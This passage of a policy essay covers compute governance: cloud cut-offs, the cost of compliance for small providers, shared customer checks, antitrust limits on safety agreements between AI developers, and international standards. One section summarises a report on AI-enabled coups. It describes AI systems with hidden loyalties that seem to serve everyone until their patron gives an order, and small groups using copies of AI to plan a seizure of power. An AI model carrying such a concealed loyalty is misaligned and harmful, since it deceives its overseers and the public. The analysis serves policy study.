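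The case shows that a provider can act within weeks, even against a powerful state customer, and can learn something from billing and usage records alone. But journalists, not Microsoft, discovered the problem. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre by the time Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS. Even in a market dominated by three companies, losing one did not necessarily leave the customer without a cloud provider.

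Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, fared worse. AWS suspended it in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, because of posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused Parler's request to restore the service. The site was offline for about a month before it returned with a much smaller hosting company.

People may approve of one of these decisions and object to the other, but in both cases a private company interpreted its own terms and acted without first going to court. The customer's chance of recovering depended largely on whether another company would supply it. A social network could manage with a small host, but a frontier developer that suddenly lost 29,000 H100s would have few other suppliers. Having so few suppliers makes a cut-off more effective against a dangerous training run, but it also makes it harder for a developer to survive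 a cut-off that is mistaken or self-interested.

Sastry and colleagues warn that poorly designed compute controls could expose private or commercially sensitive information, damage the economy and concentrate power in the governments or companies that operate them. A state that can see and stop every large computation could use that ability against political opponents. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls, collecting as little private information as possible, reviewing the controls regularly and giving procedural protections to those affected. These safeguards would be useful regardless of the number of providers.

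### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, describes the more extreme danger of a small group using AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might no longer need their consent.

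They identify three ways this could happen. AI systems that replace soldiers or officials might be built to obey a head of state or company executive personally. Developers might build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would appear to serve everyone until the person they were loyal to gave an order. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Someone who controlled a frontier developer's data centres could use a very large number of copies of such a system to work on a secret plan.

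Exclusive access is the part of the argument that depends most on concentration. If several developers have models of similar ability, and governments and courts can use them too, outsiders have a better chance of discovering and resisting a plot. Having many cloud sellers offers little protection if only one developer has the strongest model. Each additional developer, however, is another place where someone could insert hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their models for such loyalties, give several parties access to powerful capabilities, and set rules that prevent leaders from using AI systems to seize power.

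This is a forecast about AI systems that could replace large numbers of people, and nobody has carried out a coup this way. The forecast also weakens the case for putting all frontier AI under one national project. Such a project would end the domestic race, but it would give a government exclusive access, and heads of state are among the people who, according to the report, might use that access to seize power.

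### Which assumptions decide between many and few

A rough calculation shows how the dangers compare. Suppose each frontier developer adds a risk *a* of a catastrophe through accident or misuse, and the risk that one group dominates the rest is *b*/*n*, which falls as the number of developers *n* rises. The total is approximately

*an* + *b*/*n*,

and it is lowest when *n* = √(*b*/*a*). All the values below are illustrative.

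| Risk added by each developer, *a* | Domination risk with one developer, *b* | Safest number of developers | Total risk at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 4 | 8% |
| 4% | 16% | 2 | 16% |
| 0.25% | 16% | 8 | 4% |
| 1% | 4% | 2 | 4% |

If rules cut the risk from each developer from 1% to 0.25%, the safest number of developers doubles and the total risk halves. Good oversight therefore makes it safer to have more developers, and the case for keeping the number small is stronger without it.

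The formula treats *a* as fixed, but in the racing models it rises as more teams join, which favours fewer developers. How steeply it rises depends on whether cutting corners helps a developer win. If skill matters more than risk-taking, as with a high *µ* in Armstrong's model, extra competitors do less harm. The size of the prize also matters, because companies that expect to keep selling to the same customers for decades have less reason to cut corners than companies that expect the winner to take everything.

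The term *b*/*n* also depends on the assumption that developers can check one another. Five developers provide little protection if one is years ahead, or if the same cloud company supplies them all and can cut them off. A government that could take control of every data centre in its territory could dominate five developers as easily as one. In that case, courts, legislatures and limits on the government's use of AI would protect people better than competition between companies.

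Some dangers don't require a frontier developer. If an ordinary model became able to help a lone attacker build a biological weapon, thousands of customers could pose the threat, and the number of frontier developers would matter less than who could obtain the model and enough compute to run it. Identity checks and safeguards in the model would then matter more than keeping the cloud market concentrated, since even a single large provider can serve that many customers.

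## Rules meant to keep both competition and oversight

Oversight can also harm competition. A compute provider that must verify its customers, keep secure records and pass audits has to pay for staff and systems before it serves its first large customer. These costs rise slowly as a provider grows, so they take a larger share of a small provider's revenue. If small providers stop serving AI developers as a result, the largest clouds will have fewer rivals.

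Heim and colleagues expected this effect to be limited because the duties they proposed would cover only very large workloads. Whether they are right depends largely on where a government sets the threshold.

### What compliance costs a small provider

Suppose a full programme of customer checks, secure records and outside audits costs any provider $5 million a year, an illustrative figure. Identity checks alone would cost far less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's highest yearly estimate for its 2024 proposal was $82,000. The table compares both costs with a provider's revenue, assuming the three smaller providers rent out all their H100s all year at $2 an hour.

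| Provider | Yearly revenue | Identity checks alone | Full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | $100 billion | less than 0.001% | 0.005% |
| 29,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 operations in 100 days | $508 million | 0.02% | 1% |
| 2,900 H100s, enough for 10^25 operations in 100 days | $51 million | 0.2% | 10% |
| 758 H100s, the limit in the November export rule | $13 million | 0.6% | 38% |

Identity checks alone would deter hardly anyone. The full programme also fits what Heim and colleagues expect if the threshold is 10^26 operations, because the smallest provider that could host a run of that size would spend about 1% of its revenue on compliance.

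If the threshold were 10^25 operations, the smallest provider able to host a run of that size would spend 10% of its revenue on the programme, which could be its entire profit. One such run brings in about $14 million, and the programme would use up more than a third of that. Many small providers would probably turn these customers away, leaving mid-sized developers with only the larger clouds. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms therefore also makes it harder for small providers to compete.

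A small provider has fewer sites and customers than Amazon, so its programme would cost less. But some costs, such as designing the records system and hiring a first compliance officer, don't shrink much. Heim and colleagues say oversight duties may also make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments.

### Basing duties on the size of the job

A law can spare small companies by exempting small firms or small training runs. Anthropic's draft federal bill for AI developers does both. It covers companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up that earned $50 million and spent $600 million on research would be exempt, even though it could afford a training run of 10^26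 operations, which costs about $140 million.

Exempting small firms would cause more trouble in a law for compute providers, because customers could seek out exempt providers. If the law left out providers with revenue below $1 billion, the provider with 29,000 H100s in the table could host a run of 10^26 operations without checking the customer. If the duty depended on the size of the job instead, it would apply to that provider as soon as it accepted the customer. A cloud with too few chips for such a job would only have to measure its customers' use, which it already does for billing.

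Customers can get around this design by dividing a run among providers to stay below the threshold at each. A single threshold also gives a small provider a reason to limit every customer to just under it. A government could reduce this problem by adding duties in steps as compute use rises, for example identity checks at 10^24 operations, detailed records at 10^25 and outside audits at 10^26. The most expensive duties would then fall only on providers with enough revenue to pay for them.

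### Licences and audits for providers

Under a licensing scheme, a provider would need a regulator's approval before hosting any job above the threshold. The regulator would examine the provider's owners, security and ability to keep accurate records, and could withdraw the licence later. This screening addresses the risk that a bad customer would seek out a careless provider.

The US government already runs a comparable scheme, FedRAMP, which approves the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Companies and agencies gave the Government Accountability Office cost estimates that ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

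Waiting for a licence can cost a provider far more than applying for one. A provider renting out 29,000 H100s at $2 an hour each earns about $1.4 million a day, so a three-month wait would cost it about $125 million if it had no other customers for the chips. That is 25 times the yearly cost of the full compliance programme in the example above. Established clouds have other customers and can wait more easily. A regulator could protect new providers by setting itself a deadline or by granting provisional licences.

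Licensing also gives established companies a chance to influence the standard. If the rules required a certain number of security staff or years of experience, they would shut out new providers that could meet the same security goals in other ways. The rules should therefore specify what a provider must achieve, such as detecting an intruder within a set time.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who hires and pays it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The evaluators would still want developers to hire them again. If the regulator chose the auditor and collected the fee from the provider, the auditor would have less reason to please the provider. Charging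 the fee in proportion to revenue would help small providers.

US lawmakers have so far applied this idea to developers. A draft House bill would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The federal proposals had not become law by late November 2026.

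### One identity check for many providers

Providers could follow a common standard, so that each asks for the same documents and traces a customer's owners in the same way. They could also rely on a shared service that checks a customer once and issues a certificate that every provider accepts. A developer could then add a second cloud without another round of checks, so the service would help competition as well as oversight.

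A shared check also stops customers from shopping around. If thirty providers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad customer, a customer who tries them all has a 79% chance of getting through somewhere. One shared check with the same error rate keeps that chance at 5%, however many providers there are.

The drawback is that one mistake by the service could give a deceptive customer access to every cloud or shut an honest one out of all of them. The service would need a quick appeals process, and providers would still have to watch for use that didn't match the customer's stated purpose. If the largest clouds owned the service, they could set high fees or delay customers who wanted to move to a rival. A public agency or an independent body would have less reason to do so.

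Banks have found shared services hard to sustain. Singapore's financial regulator dropped a planned one in 2018 because it would have cost too much. Six large Nordic banks set up a joint company, Invidem, in 2019 and later closed it. Banks usually remain legally responsible for checks that others carry out, so they may repeat the work and save little. A law on compute could avoid this duplication by protecting providers that rely in good faith on a valid certificate.

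### Adding up one customer's use

A neutral body could deal with runs split across several clouds. Each provider would regularly report how many chip-hours each large customer had used and on what kind of chip. The body would match accounts that belonged to the same company, add up their computation and alert the regulator when the total passed the threshold.

Providers would report only use above a minimum, to keep small customers out of the system. With a threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum of 10^24, a customer would have to split a run across more than 100 providers to hide it. Running 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, so most ordinary cloud accounts would stay below the minimum.

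The totals would provide little information about the best-known developers. At 40% of peak speed, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days, and they were used mostly for purposes other than training a new model. The body would be more useful for noticing a company that nobody expected to be near the frontier.

A reporting system would also need rules for resold capacity. If a neocloud rents chips to a hyperscaler that rents them to a developer, the neocloud and the hyperscaler might both report the same chip-hours. Requiring only the firm that serves the final customer to report would avoid double counting. Developers that own their chips would have to report their own use.

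Spies and competitors would want access to the database because it would show how much compute each developer was buying and from whom. Cryptography can hide part of this information. Suppose a customer has used 40 units of computation at cloud A, 30 at cloud B and 50 at cloud C, where one unit is 10^24 operations. Each cloud splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it and sends one number to each of three servers run by different organisations.

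| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Real figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 12 | 95 | −67 | 40 |
| Cloud B | −20 | 8 | 42 | 30 |
| Cloud C | 61 | −33 | 22 | 50 |
| Total | 53 | 70 | −3 | 120 |

Each server sends its total to the regulator, which adds the three and learns that the customer has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The cloud providers learn nothing about one another's sales. Real systems draw the random numbers from a very large range, so the number a server receives doesn't reveal a provider's figure.

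The calculation can't detect when a cloud enters a false figure, and the secrecy fails if the three servers share what they receive. The calculation also hides how the work was divided, so the regulator would need the power to demand the underlying records after an alert.

### What competition law lets providers share

Without such protection, a shared record of customers and chip-hours could break competition law. A provider that knows how much a customer buys from a rival can work out how low a price it needs to offer. If all providers know this about one another, each has less reason to undercut the others.

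Authorities are already scrutinizing similar arrangements in other industries. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent US appeals court decisions on pricing software, in which liability depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. In February 2026 the UK's CMA began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data service. In the EU, exchanging information can break competition law even without a formal agreement. These cases concern prices, but a compute database that included prices or sales to named customers would raise the same problem.

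Reporting to a government as required by law carries much less antitrust risk, since the providers have not agreed anything among themselves. The government must then keep each provider's records from its competitors, which favours using a public body over a service the providers run together.

Warnings about bad customers are harder to route through a government, because providers may need them quickly. US law has a model for this in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that companies could exchange the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not information about prices, output, customers or business plans. Compute providers might similarly warn one another about forged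 company documents.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The defence bill that the House passed would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The act covers threats to computer systems, so it might not cover a warning that a customer had lied about its owners.

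A shared list of refused customers carries more antitrust risk than a warning about forged documents. If providers agree not to serve companies on the list, a court could treat the agreement as a group boycott. The risk is lower if each provider receives the facts and makes its own decision, or if the regulator decides who must be refused.

### Agreements between developers on safety limits

Competition law is a bigger obstacle when developers agree to limit what they build. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts judge most cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harm. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons.

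An agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company free to set its own timetable. The joint research is much easier to defend. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some joint research projects partial protection, including lower damages if the companies notify the authorities.

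In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. One specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents authorities from weighing safety against lost competition. Most of the specialists opposed a special exemption for AI companies but wanted the authorities to publish guidance.

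Officials have taken much the same view. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any AI developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said on 17 September 2026 that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

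Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrower measure in the annual defence bill, a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early December, so the exemption was not in force. The Justice Department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI, and the two antitrust authorities were rewriting their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, 2026).

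Guidance gives companies less protection than an exemption. It states what the authorities intend to prosecute, and courts may find it persuasive, but it doesn't stop customers from suing. One such suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A company that wants more certainty about a particular plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan.

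European law has a similar ban but states its exception more explicitly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Companies can defend an agreement if it meets four conditions: it improves production or technical progress, consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and substantial competition remains.

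Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examine fourteen ways in which AI companies could cooperate, from sharing windfall profits to helping one another avoid a dangerous race. They conclude that several of these could infringe Article 101, and they suggest ways to reduce the conflict. Under the four conditions, joint testing for dangerous abilities could pass if developers shared only the results they needed. An agreement to delay every new model by a year would be harder to defend, because the companies would have to show that nothing less would work and that customers gained from waiting.

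The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains similar conditions. It also lets a minister exclude agreements from the ban for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. In 2020 the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. An exclusion for AI safety could be equally specific, naming the companies, the permitted subjects and an end date. The European Commission can give companies informal guidance. In 2020 it issued a letter that allowed drug makers to cooperate on scarce hospital medicines.

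A limit set by law avoids most of these problems because companies can obey it without having to agree with one another. Smaller developers can also argue for different terms in the legislature, a chance they would not have in a private meeting of the largest companies.

### Security conditions on connections between clouds

Interoperability rules can include safety conditions, and the EU's Digital Markets Act already has some. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other companies access to the features of an operating system or virtual assistant that their own products use. A gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system if it can justify them.

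Apple has used such exceptions in very different ways. It checks apps sold outside its App Store for malware, a fairly narrow measure that still lets other sellers reach iPhone users. In June 2024 it also held back several new features in the EU, including its AI system Apple Intelligence, saying the interoperability rules could force it to weaken privacy and security. It released Apple Intelligence on European iPhones the following spring.

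Apple also complained that Meta had made 15 requests for access that could expose users' messages and emails. Meta replied that Apple uses privacy as an excuse when others accuse it of anticompetitive behaviour. In March 2025 the Commission specified which features Apple had to open and how it had to handle requests. Apple challenged these requirements in court.

Article 7, which covers messaging services, sets a clearer condition. A gatekeeper must connect with smaller services that ask, but the connection must preserve the same level of security, including end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp prefers partners to use the encryption protocol it uses, but allows another if they can show it is equally secure. A rival can prepare for this test in advance, and an outside expert can check whether the gatekeeper has applied it fairly.

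A rule for clouds could work in the same way. AWS might have to connect its data centres to any provider that had passed an independent security audit and checked its customers under the common standard. If AWS could decide which clouds were safe enough, it could reject rivals to keep customers from leaving. The regulator should therefore set the test and let a rejected provider appeal.

The integrity exception in Article 6(7) was written for operating systems and virtual assistants, so the Commission would need another legal basis for clouds. Article 8 requires gatekeepers to follow cybersecurity law when they carry out their duties. If the EU adopted identity checks for compute as part of that law, they would apply to a gatekeeper's connections too. Article 10 lets the Commission exempt a gatekeeper from a duty on grounds of public security, but an exemption would also remove that duty's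 benefit to competition.

### Public compute with safety conditions

A government that provides compute can attach conditions without regulating private clouds. An agency could give researchers and young companies free or cheap access if they proved their identity, described their project, allowed the agency to log their use, and tested powerful models before releasing them. Applicants who disliked the terms could use another provider.

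The UK's public Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol is large enough to train a model that passes the EU threshold for systemic risk. Its 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which contain processors of the same generation as the H100, could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. But this would require the whole machine, which many research projects share, and the total is less than a fifth of the American thresholds.

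A government could instead rent capacity from private providers. At $2 an hour each, 2,900 H100s would cost about $51 million a year and could complete three runs of 10^25 operations in that time. Renting from neoclouds that met the common standard would give smaller providers a customer and a reason to pay for compliance, while renting from the largest cloud would strengthen that company.

The conditions would have little effect on developers that can afford their own compute, including all frontier developers. A government would also be overseeing users of its own machines, and might relax the conditions for a project it wanted to succeed. An outside body would have to review such cases.

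### An international standard

Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt their scheme so that customers cannot avoid it by moving their work, and they cite the rules against money laundering as a precedent. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets those rules. It cannot pass laws, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following its 40 recommendations.

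Officials and experts from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that being listed reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

A similar body for compute could set a minimum standard for identity checks and records and send teams to assess its members. Exporting governments could require licences for AI chips going to countries that failed the assessment. This could put strong pressure on those countries because so few companies make advanced chips. The United States already requires licences for five countries, but it chose them on its own. A joint assessment would let a country know what it had to change to get off the list. It would also help competition between cloud providers,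 since none could win customers by operating from a country with weaker checks.

Countries can adopt rules without applying them well. In 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, but only 9% were effective at stopping criminals from misusing companies or hiding who owns them. Checks on compute customers depend on the same ownership information.

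Banks have also reacted to the rules by dropping whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one, a practice the FATF calls de-risking. Compute providers might do the same with every start-up from a listed country, harming small developers that had done nothing wrong. The standard could require a provider to give a reason for each refusal and let the customer appeal.

China belongs to the FATF, but it would be a difficult member of a compute body, which would ask it to let foreign assessors examine its data centres while the United States limits its access to chips. Without China, the members could set common rules for the clouds and chips they control, but Chinese providers could serve customers those clouds refused. Other governments would also need assurance that a US-led scheme would not expose their citizens' data. Heim and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving standards developed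 by industry, but say more research is needed on what would persuade countries to join.
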